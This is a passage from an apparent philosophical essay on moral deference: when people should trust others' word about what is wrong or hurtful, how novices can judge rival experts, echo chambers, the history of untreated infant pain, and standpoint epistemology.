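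Jones and Schroeter (2014) warn that people who refuse even limited deference and trust themselves too much make it harder to deliberate together. Peter's housemates, for example, lost a member who shared their opposition to sexism. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, goes further than Jones and argues that people who are not marginalised, including philosophers in their work, should defer to marginalised people's moral testimony about their own experiences of marginalisation.

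### Knowing that it is wrong without knowing why

Hills's own objection is that deference seldom provides *moral understanding*. To understand why the baths are wrong, the daughter must be able to follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She must also be able to work from the reasons to the verdict and back, both here and in similar cases. Hills compares these abilities to knowing how to ride a bicycle, which people learn through practice rather than from a description.

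Understanding matters partly because new cases keep arising. If the daughter knows only that the daily baths are wrong, she won't know what to do about a painful haircut. Hills also argues that an act has *moral worth* only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but on Hills's view his act lacks this worth.

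Howell doubts that deference prevents people from acting for the right reasons. He imagines two people, Bobby and Sally, who learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so. Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong, and the priest's saying so is not part of her reason. Hills can answer that Sally still isn't responding to whatever makes lying wrong. Howell and Hills may both be right, because "the right reason" can mean the wrongness of lying or the considerations that explain it.

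Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, replies more broadly that if lack of understanding made a moral belief improper, it would also count against beliefs formed by intuition, which nearly everyone accepts. Most people think that they may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but not that they may push a man in front of it to save the five. Philosophers have struggled for decades to explain the difference, but few tell people to give up these judgements until they can. Similarly, someone may feel that a joke about a colleague's stammer is cruel, and that a joke about his terrible parking is not, without being able to say why. If they may trust this feeling without understanding it, then lack of understanding can't be what makes it wrong to trust a friend who has the same feeling.

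This reply refutes the claim that understanding explains the asymmetry between moral and factual deference, but it does less to answer the worry about new cases. A person with a good sense of what is cruel can judge the next joke herself, whereas a person who has only been told "don't joke about his stammer" has to ask again.

Hills thinks deference falls short of an ideal but may still be the best choice for a particular person. She compares moral judgement with temperance. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one may do better to have none. Similarly, some people with poor moral judgement should practise using it, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

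How long the deference lasts also matters. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, points out that forming a moral belief on someone's word is much less troubling than still holding it on that basis twenty years later. A student who accepts a professor's conclusion in class and later works out the reasons has done nothing shameful. Relying on a friend's word for twenty years does not seem disappointing either when the belief is non-moral, such as a fact about arctic foxes. Knutzen recommends deferring only when the matter is urgent, since otherwise one can suspend judgement and think. The daughter has to decide about tomorrow's bath today, but she has months to ask the nurse why it is wrong.

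### Character and authenticity

Howell thinks Hills has missed what is most troubling about deference. He describes Urkel, who has no moral intuitions and looks up all his basic moral premises, but can explain and extend them as well as anyone. Ursula can't explain her moral judgements and often fails to follow sophisticated explanations, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Ursula seems the better person, even though Urkel has most of what Hills asks for and she does not.

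Howell concludes that a moral belief should fit with a person's feelings, motives and other values, as it does in someone with a virtue such as kindness. A belief taken on trust may not connect with any of these. He compares it to believing that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera because a critic says so, while feeling nothing when hearing it. Sometimes the need to defer also reveals a fault that was already there, since anyone who has to ask whether suffering is bad must lack feelings that most people have. But Howell attributes these faults to the person, not the act of deferring, and he accepts that people should often defer.

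Hills replies that people who "just see" that they should help the needy may not care much about it either, and that a belief taken on trust may fit well with a person's other beliefs. It can also be a first step towards virtue. Fileva adds that a wise and virtuous person might form a belief in a better way, but that this does not make deferring inappropriate.

These replies are enough to defend deferring, but Howell's point still matters to someone who wants to spare others hurt, because feelings affect how people carry out a decision. A daughter who stops the baths only because the nurse told her to may still sigh or grip her father's arm too hard when he resists getting dressed. If she had come to feel what the baths were like for him, she would probably be gentler in the rest of his care.

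Another objection is that people who defer on moral questions are not being true to themselves. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that this explains why deference seems wrong, and Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested his suggestion in two experiments. In the first, 451 Americans read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. A trustworthy friend tells her that eating meat is wrong. Some participants read that she believed the friend and became a vegetarian, while others read that she thought the matter through and reached the same conclusion. Those who read that she deferred felt less positive about her (2.86 against 3.60 on a 5-point scale) and agreed less that she was being true to herself (2.50 against 3.82).

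The second experiment, with about 900 participants, added a version in which the friend tells Eleanor how to cook meat.

| Average rating, out of 7 | Deferred | Thought it through |
|---|---|---|
| Moral question: feelings about Eleanor | 4.11 | 4.81 |
| Moral question: true to herself | 3.59 | 5.09 |
| Cooking question: feelings about Eleanor | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| Cooking question: true to herself | 4.85 | 5.60 |

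In both experiments, statistical analysis suggested that doubts about authenticity partly explained why participants felt cooler towards the moral deferrer. But the moral story said that Eleanor asked her friend "rather than thinking further", a phrase missing from the cooking story, so participants may have disliked her apparent laziness. Their feelings towards her still averaged slightly above the neutral point of 4, so they did not condemn her.

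Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't show that deferring is wrong. Mogensen himself doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny, and Fileva argues that moral considerations easily override it. If the daughter is inclined to carry on with a painful routine, being true to herself is a poor reason to do so.

Brick also describes an earlier study by James Andow, in which people were less willing to count a moral belief as knowledge if it came from testimony than if it came from first-hand experience. There was some evidence that this was because they expected more disagreement and deception about moral matters. If so, people distrust moral advice partly because they distrust advisers, which would be a more sensible reason than a concern for authenticity.

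### Everyone's moral compass

Fileva rejects the explanations based on understanding, virtue and authenticity because they consider each believer in isolation. She argues that people in Western societies expect every competent adult to help the community find out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. She calls this *collective moral governance*. People contribute intuitions as well as arguments, since someone who finds a conclusion repugnant gives everyone else a reason to check it. They therefore start with a presumption against moral deference, which good reasons can overcome. Physics has no similar presumption, because nobody expects to learn more physics by polling everyone.

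Fileva thinks this arrangement also protects a community from bad authorities. A moral leader may turn out to be selfish, and even a wise one can't take every perspective into account. Suppose eleven committee members each judge correctly 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority will be right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If they all defer to that adviser, they lose this advantage, and if the adviser is hostile, they will all be wrong together. In practice people share prejudices, so a real committee would gain less from voting, but it would still have some chance of noticing a mistake.

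Fileva acknowledges that some religious and traditional societies accept moral deference more readily, so her account describes only one way of organising moral life. It also gives no reason to object to deferring when the stakes are high. A person can often defer and still share her own view because, as Howell notes, one can act on advice without believing it. Howell might wear the shirt his wife recommends while having no opinion about whether it looks best. Similarly, a committee member can reduce the risk of doing wrong by voting as a better judge advises, and still tell the other members that she doesn't see why.

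### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what an agent who defers should do with her own reasons for thinking otherwise. On the *replacement* account, which Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski support, the adviser's word takes the place of those reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) summarises their argument from track records, which is that if the adviser reliably does better than the agent, any compromise between their views will make her less accurate. In the nurse's case, a daughter who always follows the nurse is right 90 times in 100, but if she sides with herself in a random half of their 34 disagreements, she is right only 80 times.

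On the *total evidence* account, the agent treats the adviser's word as a strong reason and weighs it with her own reasons. She need not give the two judgements equal weight. When the daughter disagrees with the nurse, the chance that the nurse is right falls from 90% to about 79% (27/34), so she should still follow the nurse, but a little less confidently. Lange defends this account for AI advisers. He argues that users should normally defer to a system that has proved reliable, but should reconsider if it is working outside its tested field, makes systematic errors, contradicts an equally reliable source, or has probably missed something the user knows.

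The accounts lead to different decisions when the agent is unusually sure of something. The daughter's 70% is an average, and on some questions she may be almost certain to be right. Suppose the nurse says that it is fine to slap a patient who won't hold still. If the daughter is right about such plain cruelty 99% of the time and the nurse 90%, the chance that the nurse is right when they disagree is (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99), or about 8%. The daughter would refuse if she used her total evidence, but she would have no grounds to object if she had strictly replaced her own reasons with the nurse's word.

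Keeping her own reasons also helps the daughter notice a bad adviser whose errors are less obvious. If the nurse is right 90% of the time, the daughter should expect to disagree with her on about 17 of every 50 questions. If the nurse is right only 30% of the time, they will disagree on about 29. Even a mediocre judge can therefore detect a consistently bad adviser, as long as she forms her own view each time and remembers it. This won't expose an adviser who is honest on 49 questions and lies on the fiftieth.

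A defender of replacement could let the daughter use her own judgement to decide whether to keep trusting the nurse, but not to decide about the bath. She could then notice the growing number of disagreements. However, she would also have to keep forming her own opinions, which removes most of what made replacement different in practice. If a single outrageous instruction can also end her trust at once, little of that difference remains.

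### When the aim is only not to hurt

Someone whose only aim is to avoid hurting others does not need an adviser to tell her that suffering is bad. Most of what she needs to learn is whether an act will hurt someone, how badly, and for how long. Taking this on trust is impure deference, which pessimists about moral deference allow.

Her aim does not answer every moral question, though. The baths hurt the father now, but without them he may get a painful infection in the winter. Even if the daughter knew the exact risk, she might not know how much pain now is worth accepting to prevent worse pain later. If she asks the nurse to weigh the two for her, her deference is pure but derivative, because the nurse is applying a concern they share. The pessimists' objections apply more strongly if she asks whether some other good, such as honesty, justifies hurting him, but then she wants more than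 to avoid hurting people.

Hills's point about moral worth, Howell's about virtue and the objection from authenticity are mainly about what deference reveals about the daughter or does to her. If she rejected good advice for these reasons, her father would suffer for the sake of her character. She has more reason to worry about how deference affects him. If she never learns why the baths are wrong, she may hurt him in some other way when the nurse is off duty. If she stops forming her own views, she won't notice when the nurse's advice gets worse. She can reduce both risks by following the nurse's advice about tomorrow's bath and asking her to explain it.

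## Recognising an expert on harm without being one

The daughter gains from following the nurse only if the nurse is a good judge of what hurts her patients. If a second nurse contradicts the first, the daughter has to choose between them, and she may know too little about dementia to follow their dispute. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably make such a choice without becoming an expert. He counts people as experts only if they have a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it, whatever their reputation.

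### Five kinds of evidence about rival experts

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have: the rivals' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' opinions of their competence, their interests and biases, and their past records. To see how well each works for a claim about harm, suppose that a head teacher reads pupils' marks aloud in class. One psychologist tells her that this distresses the weaker pupils for months. Another tells her that they forget it by lunchtime.

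The head teacher probably can't assess the two psychologists' arguments directly, because many of the premises will be what Goldman calls *esoteric*, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. She can still notice that one psychologist answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some sign of greater knowledge. A quick, smooth delivery is a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. When the question is what hurts people, she also has to allow for her own feelings, since a story about one sobbing child may move her more than a survey of five hundred children.

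She might count how many other psychologists take each side. But Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds nothing to his word. In general, a second expert's agreement with the first is extra evidence for a claim only if

P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is false).

Suppose the head teacher starts out undecided, and the first psychologist has an 80% chance of believing that the practice is hurtful if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If this psychologist believes it is hurtful, the head teacher should become 80% confident. If an equally reliable psychologist reached the same view independently, that should rise to 94%. But if the second opinion came from a former student who repeats whatever the first psychologist thinks, the head teacher should stay at 80%,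 even if fifty such students agreed. Advice about offence often spreads by copying. The training sheet that Friedersdorf traced through American universities may have looked better supported each time another institution adopted it, even if nobody had checked it again.

Qualifications also reflect agreement within a profession. An examining body certifies trainees who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so its certificate is only as reliable as the profession's knowledge. This matters for the head teacher because Goldman thinks a book by Robyn Dawes casts serious doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, despite their many credentials.

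Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman describes a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap might have an innocent explanation, such as companies funding studies of drugs that already looked promising, but it is large enough to make a reader cautious. The head teacher should ask whether the psychologist who warns her also sells a course on classroom humiliation. A bias that a whole profession shares is much harder to detect. If psychologists have seldom asked children what they mind, both of her advisers may have missed the same thing.

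Goldman thinks that past records may be the best evidence of expertise. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present answer can still judge some earlier ones, because a claim can be esoteric when an expert makes it and easy to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. An untrained person can also tell whether a repaired air conditioner works. An expert who is repeatedly right in this way, especially on questions with many possible answers, is probably not just lucky. The novice can then extend some trust to people whom that expert has trained or recommends.

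Some claims about harm can be tested in the same way. If the first psychologist predicts that certain pupils will start missing school on days when marks come out, the head teacher can check the register. But she learns more by acting on advice that something is harmless than by acting on a warning. If she goes on reading the marks aloud, she may see pupils become miserable, but if she stops, she won't find out whether they would have. An over-cautious adviser can therefore go years without being proved wrong, and a hostile adviser can build up a good record in order to exploit it.

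### The credentials problem and the missing eye test

A record is useful only if the novice can eventually see who was right. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argues that she never can on moral questions, and Nguyen explains Cholbi's argument in detail in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*. Cholbi defines a moral expert as someone who very reliably gives correct moral advice. To recognise that advice as correct, a person must already be good at judging moral questions. She could examine the adviser's reasons instead, but she would need the same ability to tell good moral reasons from bad ones. Cholbi concludes that non-experts cannot identify moral experts. Experts can, but he thinks they don't need to, because they can answer the question themselves. If he is right, moral expertise may exist, but people who lack it cannot benefit from it.

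Cholbi later made the novice's task look harder. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (2018), he argues that moral expertise consists partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. A head teacher looking for an expert would then seem to need some idea of which theory that is, and philosophers have not agreed on one. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* holds that the competence of ethicists who advise hospitals on difficult cases doesn't depend on settling this debate, since ethicists in a single department may favour different theories. If such colleagues still agree about a patient, their agreement counts for more by Goldman's test than that of people who all reason from the same theory.

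Sarah McGrath makes the separate point that no independent test shows whose moral vision is faulty. By contrast, if two people disagree about what a distant sign says, a doctor can use an eye test to find out whose sight is faulty, and both can accept the result. Nguyen explains that Cholbi asks whether one person can find a moral expert for herself, while McGrath asks for a way of testing experts that people who disagree could all accept. The head teacher might have excellent grounds for trusting a particular adviser on whether it is fair to read out marks, and still be unable to convince an angry parent who trusts someone else.

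Nguyen calls an agreed method of this kind a *public licence*. He thinks nobody can establish one for morality if morality has no outside test and people's moral views differ substantially. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, which gives little reason to think that philosophers could supply one. The vast majority believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it, but they disagreed about what it consists in. They were also vouching for their own training, so the angry parent could fairly point out that they had an interest in the answer.

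### Cognitive islands

Nguyen generalises the difficulty beyond morality. He calls a field a *cognitive island* if only people with expertise in it can tell who the experts are, which happens when it meets two conditions:

1. There is no test of expertise whose result an inexpert person can interpret.
2. The field is not linked to another field that has such a test.

Axe-throwing fails the first condition, because anyone can see whether the axe hit the target. Particle physics may meet that condition, since most people can't tell a good paper from nonsense. But it fails the second, because nuclear engineers rely on the work of particle physicists, and anyone can see that reactors produce power. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, Nguyen calls this sort of check *indirect calibration*. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely islands, though he doesn't try to prove this.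 He also allows for degrees. He calls high finance before the mortgage crash a "cognitive swamp", because the tests existed but were so obscure that outsiders were nearly helpless for a time.

Nguyen thinks Cholbi's conclusion is too strong even if morality is an island, a domain where people need some expertise to recognise experts. Cholbi seems to divide people into complete novices, who can't find an expert, and experts, who don't need one. Most people are in between. They have enough moral judgement to recognise a better judge, but still need one because their own judgement is flawed.

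In one of his cases, adapted from Jones's story of Peter, the narrator is generally a good judge of moral matters but tends to slip up about race. Jokes he thought were harmless have hurt people. His friend Jed judges moral questions well, has a good sense of humour and doesn't overreact. When Jed says that the narrator's idea for a Day of the Dead Halloween costume is racially and culturally insensitive, the narrator doesn't see the problem, but he trusts Jed and goes as Thor. He has tested Jed on matters he can judge well himself, and infers that Jed is also reliable on matters he judges poorly. The inference works only if people who judge well on some moral matters tend to judge well on others.

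That is probably true to some extent, but a man with a blind spot about race is badly placed to judge who is oversensitive about it. The narrator says he wouldn't trust just anyone about race, because he thinks many people are oversensitive. He may be dismissing the people who see most clearly, and choosing Jed because Jed objects to his jokes less often than they do.

In another of Nguyen's cases, the narrator finds a subtle remark by her spouse hurtful but wonders whether she is overreacting. She describes the conversation to Jenny, a sensitive friend whom she considers morally trustworthy, and Jenny agrees that the remark was subtly malicious. The narrator becomes surer that her spouse wronged her and decides to bring it up that night. She isn't deferring to Jenny, because she already suspected as much. Nguyen finds it hard to imagine a morally engaged life without this sort of confirmation.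 He adds that people whose friends would point out their faults can take even those friends' silence as slight evidence that they have behaved well.

Goldman's condition on agreement applies to Jenny too. She has heard only one side, from someone who is upset. Suppose the narrator thinks the remark is equally likely to have been malicious or innocent. If Jenny would agree with her nine times in ten either way, Jenny's agreement is comforting but doesn't change the probability of malice. If Jenny would agree nine times in ten about a malicious remark but only three times in ten about an innocent one, the narrator can become 75% confident of malice. To rely on Jenny's agreement, the narrator needs Jenny to have sometimes told her that she was overreacting.

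These cases raise the question of how anyone could recognise a better judge than herself. If she rates advisers by how often they agree with her, every disagreement seems to count against the adviser. Nguyen replies that she can also look at how she and an adviser came to agree. His narrator's academic adviser, Scott, keeps challenging his considered views with new arguments, which on reflection the narrator usually finds better than his own. Enoch's narrator had a similar reason to trust Alon, whose criticisms of each war he came to share within weeks.

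### Runaway echo chambers

All these methods rely on the judgement of the person choosing the adviser, so Nguyen argues that someone whose moral judgement is badly wrong will use the methods to choose bad advisers. A racist may pick a more fanatical racist, find that this adviser expresses his own feelings unusually well, and become surer of them. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can form when a person uses her beliefs to choose the experts she relies on to check those same beliefs, and has no way to check the beliefs or the experts independently of her own judgement.

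A simple calculation shows how this can happen. In it, an agent faces a long series of yes-or-no questions about what is wrong and has no way of finding out who was right. One adviser answers 80% correctly and the other 20%, everyone's errors are independent, and the agent chooses the adviser who agrees with her more often.

| Agent's own accuracy | Agrees with the good adviser | Agrees with the bad adviser | Accuracy after deferring |
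|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 38% | 80% |
| 55% | 53% | 47% | 80% |
| 40% | 44% | 56% | 20% |

Both of the better judges improve by deferring, although the one who is right 55% of the time would need to compare a great many answers to be sure which adviser agreed with her more. The worst judge uses the same method, follows her adviser on every question, and ends up wrong four times as often as she is right. This is why Nguyen says that experts on a cognitive island cannot serve as a safety net. They can help people whose judgement is roughly sound, but not those who have gone completely astray.

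In this example, deferring harms the agent only if her judgment is worse than chance. Few sincere people are that unreliable about morality as a whole, so the danger is probably greatest on narrower subjects, where a prejudice can make someone wrong nearly every time. The narrator with the costume could be this unreliable about race if he did not know about his blind spot.

People in a runaway echo chamber need not be lazy or malicious. Nguyen contrasts it with echo chambers that media figures create by teaching their audience to distrust everyone else. In *There is no fresh air*, Carey and Ventham defend echo chambers as unavoidable and sometimes good for people, but they are discussing another of his accounts, in which echo chambers work by manipulating trust. They may well be right that people with limited time have to filter what they hear, but that doesn't help someone whose filter favours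 mistaken views.

She could drop the filter and listen to everyone equally. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which this policy spreads true beliefs only if confident people are more likely to be right. Otherwise, it spreads whatever beliefs are most entrenched. The worst judge in the table would do far better if she could see how the cases turned out, because she would then find that one adviser was right four times as often as the other.

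### Whether hurt is a cognitive island

People can often find out what distresses others by seeing how things turned out. The head teacher can give her pupils an anonymous questionnaire, watch who stops volunteering answers, and compare attendance with a class whose teacher keeps marks private. The narrator with the costume discovered his blind spot because people he had joked with were hurt, and he could see that without a sound view of racial insensitivity. Physical injury is often even easier to check. A hearing test can show that a factory's noise has damaged a worker's ears, whatever the worker or the owner thinks about noisy jobs. Claims about distress and injury are also linked to medicine and psychology, whose predictions people can test in other ways. So most questions about hurt meet neither of Nguyen's conditions.

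The agent cannot check advice about which hurts are wrong in the same way. Suppose the head teacher's checks show that reading the marks aloud makes a third of the weaker pupils miserable for a week and leads the class to work slightly harder. One adviser calls this an unacceptable way to treat children, and the other thinks the extra work justifies it. The head teacher could not learn from a questionnaire which of them is right. Nor would a good record of predicting distress show that an adviser weighs it well, since a skilled bully may predict better than anyone what will make a child cry.

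Jed's word "insensitive", like Sue's "microaggression", combines a factual claim and a verdict. The narrator can separate the two by asking Jed who would be upset by the costume and how to find out. If Jed can answer, the narrator can at least check the factual claim without accepting the verdict.

Facts can also undermine a verdict. If someone defends reading the marks aloud by saying that the pupils soon forget, evidence that they remember for months removes that defence. *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* says that many ethical uncertainties in hospitals come from uncertainty about empirical or clinical matters, such as whether someone is in pain.

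These checks are weakest when the affected person can't speak and nobody has found another way to measure what they feel. A claim about distress may then be as hard for an outsider to assess as high finance was before the crash.

### Surgery on infants

Newborn babies can't say what hurts, and for much of the twentieth century many medical experts underestimated their pain. AVMA's *Evolution of pain management in children holds parallels for animals* (2001) reports a talk by Benjamin Lee, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, who said that until the late nineteenth century people believed children felt pain more intensely than adults. As embryology and neuroscience developed, experts came to think infants were less capable of feeling it.

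In a 1987 review, Anand and Hickey summarised why experts had doubted that newborns feel pain. Early studies had concluded that newborns responded to painful stimuli without using the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and could not perceive or locate pain. Because infants might not remember painful experiences, experts doubted that they could interpret pain as adults do. Some also argued that a high pain threshold would be useful to a baby during birth.

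For many years, infants underwent major surgery with little or no anaesthesia and no pain relief afterwards, according to *New techniques, new challenges*. *The use of opioids in neonates* (1987) reports that the surgical intensive care unit at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, admitted 933 newborns between 1980 and 1984 and gave opioids after surgery to 131 of them (14%).

Disbelief in infant pain does not fully explain this. According to *Changes in Physicians' Perceptions and Practices on Neonatal Pain Management*, the prevailing belief in the 1980s and early 1990s was that newborns do not feel pain. But *Paediatric anaesthetists' perceptions of neonatal and infant pain* (1988) reports on a questionnaire sent to all 66 members of the association of paediatric anaesthetists in Britain and Ireland. Most of the 60 who replied believed that even newborns feel pain, but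 they were still reluctant to prescribe pain relief. *Fetal Pain* says that many clinicians in the 1980s justified their practice by the risks of opiates, not by evidence that babies were insensitive to pain. At Great Ormond Street, opioids did slow the breathing of four babies so much that doctors could not at first take them off their ventilators.

So the specialists were wrong partly about how much babies suffered and partly about whether it was safe to relieve their pain. The mistake appears to have been honest, and a parent in 1985 would have struggled to detect it with Goldman's five kinds of evidence. A surgeon could give learned arguments for light anaesthesia, had excellent qualifications and many colleagues who did the same, and had no obvious interest in letting a baby suffer. His record might also have looked good, because a parent could see whether babies survived their operations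 but not what they felt during them.

Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues found a way to measure part of what had been missing. Their *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987) included 16 premature babies who needed an operation to close a blood vessel near the heart. All received nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and a form of curare, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. A paralysed baby can't cry or pull away, so the curare hid signs of pain that a surgeon might otherwise have noticed. The researchers also gave eight babies fentanyl, a powerful opioid.

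The babies who did not get fentanyl had significantly larger changes in blood sugar and in adrenaline, noradrenaline and several other stress hormones than the babies who did. Urine tests on the second and third days after surgery suggested that they were also breaking down more muscle. They had more circulatory and metabolic complications as well.

The trial was small, and it measured the body's stress response, which can occur without any felt pain. The researchers concluded only that premature babies have a substantial stress response under this kind of anaesthesia and that preventing it might improve their recovery. But this was enough to challenge both of the usual reasons for withholding opioids. Babies were clearly not too immature to react strongly to surgery, and in this trial those given the opioid recovered better. In Nguyen's terms, infant pain had seemed to lack a test that outsiders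 could use, but it was linked to the study of stress hormones and to complications that any parent would recognise as bad.

In the trial, fentanyl probably reduced babies' suffering and also seemed to reduce complications. This made it easier to decide how much risk to a baby's breathing is worth accepting to spare it pain, but the trial could not answer that question. If fentanyl had spared babies pain but made more of them ill, doctors would still have had to weigh one against the other. Nor could a hormone test refute someone who agreed that babies suffer but thought that pain they would forget did not matter.

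Practice had already begun to change. The share of newborns at Great Ormond Street who received opioids rose from 9.7% to 27.2% during the five years of the study there. Andersen (2020), in *To know where we came from*, says that personal stories did as much as research to bring about change. Andersen's example is Jill Lawson, who made the lack of pain relief for infants widely known after her premature son had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. Lawson was not an expert, but she could see that her son's doctors had done something to him that they would not have done to an adult.

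According to *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers*, a survey published in 1996 found that all the paediatric anaesthetists who responded in Britain and Ireland thought newborns feel pain, whereas 13% had apparently denied it in the 1988 survey. The anaesthetists in the earlier survey had relied on signs of pain that could be misleading. In *Personal perspectives*, Ruth Grunau describes how she and the psychologist Kenneth Craig adapted a method of coding adults' facial movements for use with newborns, which gave doctors a reliable measure of infants' reactions to pain. Adults who have undergone the same procedures can also provide evidence. *New techniques, new challenges* quotes a patient who was awake while doctors inserted a breathing tube and who felt unable to swallow.

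Almost any doctor will now tell a parent that babies feel pain, but hospitals still often leave that pain untreated. *A blinded randomised placebo-controlled trial investigating the efficacy of morphine analgesia*, a trial protocol from 2017, states that an infant in intensive care undergoes about ten painful procedures a day on average, and that staff provide specific pain relief less than a quarter of the time, even counting comforts such as being held against the mother's skin. Parents therefore still have good reason to ask what the ward will do to relieve their baby's pain.

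## Deferring to affected groups and to those who speak for them

Unlike babies, most people can say what hurts them. Suppose a café owner marks her all-gender toilet with a picture of a mermaid. A non-binary customer, who identifies as neither a man nor a woman, tells her that such signs are harmful even when well meant and asks her to take it down, but has no time to explain why. In *Why You Ought to Defer*, Pearlman and Williams use a similar case to argue that the owner ought to take the customer's word. She could also consult an organisation for non-binary people or a professional body's advice on signs. Such advisers may have heard from hundreds of people, but their accounts are second- or third-hand.

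### Thomas's case for moral deference

The philosopher Laurence Thomas made an early case for taking the customer's word in *Moral Deference*, an article of 1993. He was writing about people in a *diminished social category*, meaning a group that society unjustly treats as worth less than others. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Living in such a group shapes what a person fears, expects and remembers, and therefore how an insult feels.
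2. An outsider cannot acquire those feelings and memories by imagining them.
3. Therefore, when a member describes what she has suffered as a member, an outsider should presume that her account is right.

For example, a shop assistant who follows a customer around would annoy anyone. A Black customer whom assistants have followed since he was a boy may also feel that someone has again taken him for a thief.

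Thomas asks the listener not just to agree but to hear the person out without saying she knows how he feels, and to keep listening until she has some grasp of what the injury has done to him. She may then be able to *bear witness*, or speak about it to others in a way he would trust. The presumption can be overturned. Thomas applies it to people who speak in good faith and know what they are talking about, and he doesn't say they are never mistaken.

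The second step fits the experiments on perspective taking, in which people who tried harder to imagine others' feelings did not judge those feelings more accurately. But the conclusion covers only some of what a member might say. If the customer says "that sign makes me feel like a joke", they have first-person authority about their own feelings. If they say that the sign hurts non-binary people in general, they are reporting other people's feelings. They probably know more about those feelings than the owner does, but they could be wrong.

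Thomas's listener also differs from Melanie, who wanted the ethicist's conclusion about meat without the arguments. Thomas wants the listener to believe first so that she will listen long enough to understand.

### What standpoint epistemology claims

Thomas's argument depends on the idea that people's place in society affects what they can know. *Standpoint epistemology* develops this idea into a theory. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, trace the theory to Karl Marx and his followers, who held that workers were better placed than factory owners to see how the owners exploited them. In the 1970s and 1980s, feminists such as Nancy Hartsock made a similar argument about women, and Patricia Hill Collins made one about Black women.

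According to Tilton's *That's Above My Paygrade* (2024), standpoint theorists usually claim that what people know depends partly on their social position, and that marginalised people have some advantages in learning how society works. On their view, these advantages do not amount to understanding until people work at it. They conclude that at least some research should start from marginalised people's lives.

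Tilton attributes the advantages to evidence, friction and incentives. The café's customer has to choose a door in every public building, and so notices things about doors that the owner never has to. If the customer hears that non-binary people are confused, but knows many who are not, this friction gives them a reason to doubt the claim. They also have more to gain than the owner from finding out why people make it.

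All this gives the customer a *perspective*. A *standpoint* is the critical understanding that people may build from it, usually together. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) gives an example. Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she had no name for her reason for leaving, and the state refused her claim. She and other women met to compare experiences, found that nearly all of them had a similar story, and settled on the term "sexual harassment". Each woman already knew that she was distressed, but she learned only by working with the others that her distress was part of a pattern and that she had not brought it on herself.

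Standpoint theorists therefore reject the view that belonging to a marginalised group automatically gives a person better knowledge. That view could not explain why some members accept demeaning beliefs about their own group, as with the gay man in Pearlman and Williams who says his attraction to men is morally reprehensible. When someone is choosing an adviser, membership is a stronger reason to expect useful evidence than to expect a correct explanation.

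### Whether outsiders can understand

Some people go further and say that outsiders can never understand. Tilton calls this the *strong epistemic disadvantage thesis* and reconstructs the argument for it:

1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without the standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about that group's oppression.
3. Therefore, people in dominant positions face such limits.

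If this is right, the café owner can do little except defer. Tilton rejects the first premise, citing two white feminists. In 1975 Susan Brownmiller published an important analysis of rape as a means of controlling women, but, as Angela Davis pointed out, she relied on the myth that Black men are especially prone to rape. Gerda Lerner, also white, had already criticised that myth in 1972, so being white did not make Brownmiller's mistake inevitable, though it may have made it more likely.

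Tilton also argues that the thesis excuses ignorance, since people can hardly be blamed for not learning what they could never have learned. But the philosopher Charles Mills and others have argued that privileged people often keep themselves ignorant because it suits them. An owner who says "I could never understand what it's like for you" sounds humble, but she is also giving herself an excuse not to read about it.

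This does not refute Thomas. He says that outsiders cannot have a member's feelings and memories, while Tilton says that they can learn how the oppression works without seeing through a member's eyes. The owner may never know how it feels to find a mermaid on the only door meant for you, but she can learn that people who feel this way have often been called imaginary.

She could also overestimate what she has learned. Tilton takes seriously Mariana Ortega's warning about white feminists who read and cite women of colour, sincerely care about them, and still misunderstand them. Talking to people, unlike reading a book, gives them a chance to correct her.

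Tilton and Toole object to making deference a habit. Like Hills, they worry that someone who only defers will be no better prepared for the next case. The owner also can't explain her decision to her staff, and if she always defers, marginalised people have to look for evidence and ask good questions for her. Tilton and Toole think she should give the customer's testimony special weight and treat it as the start of an inquiry.

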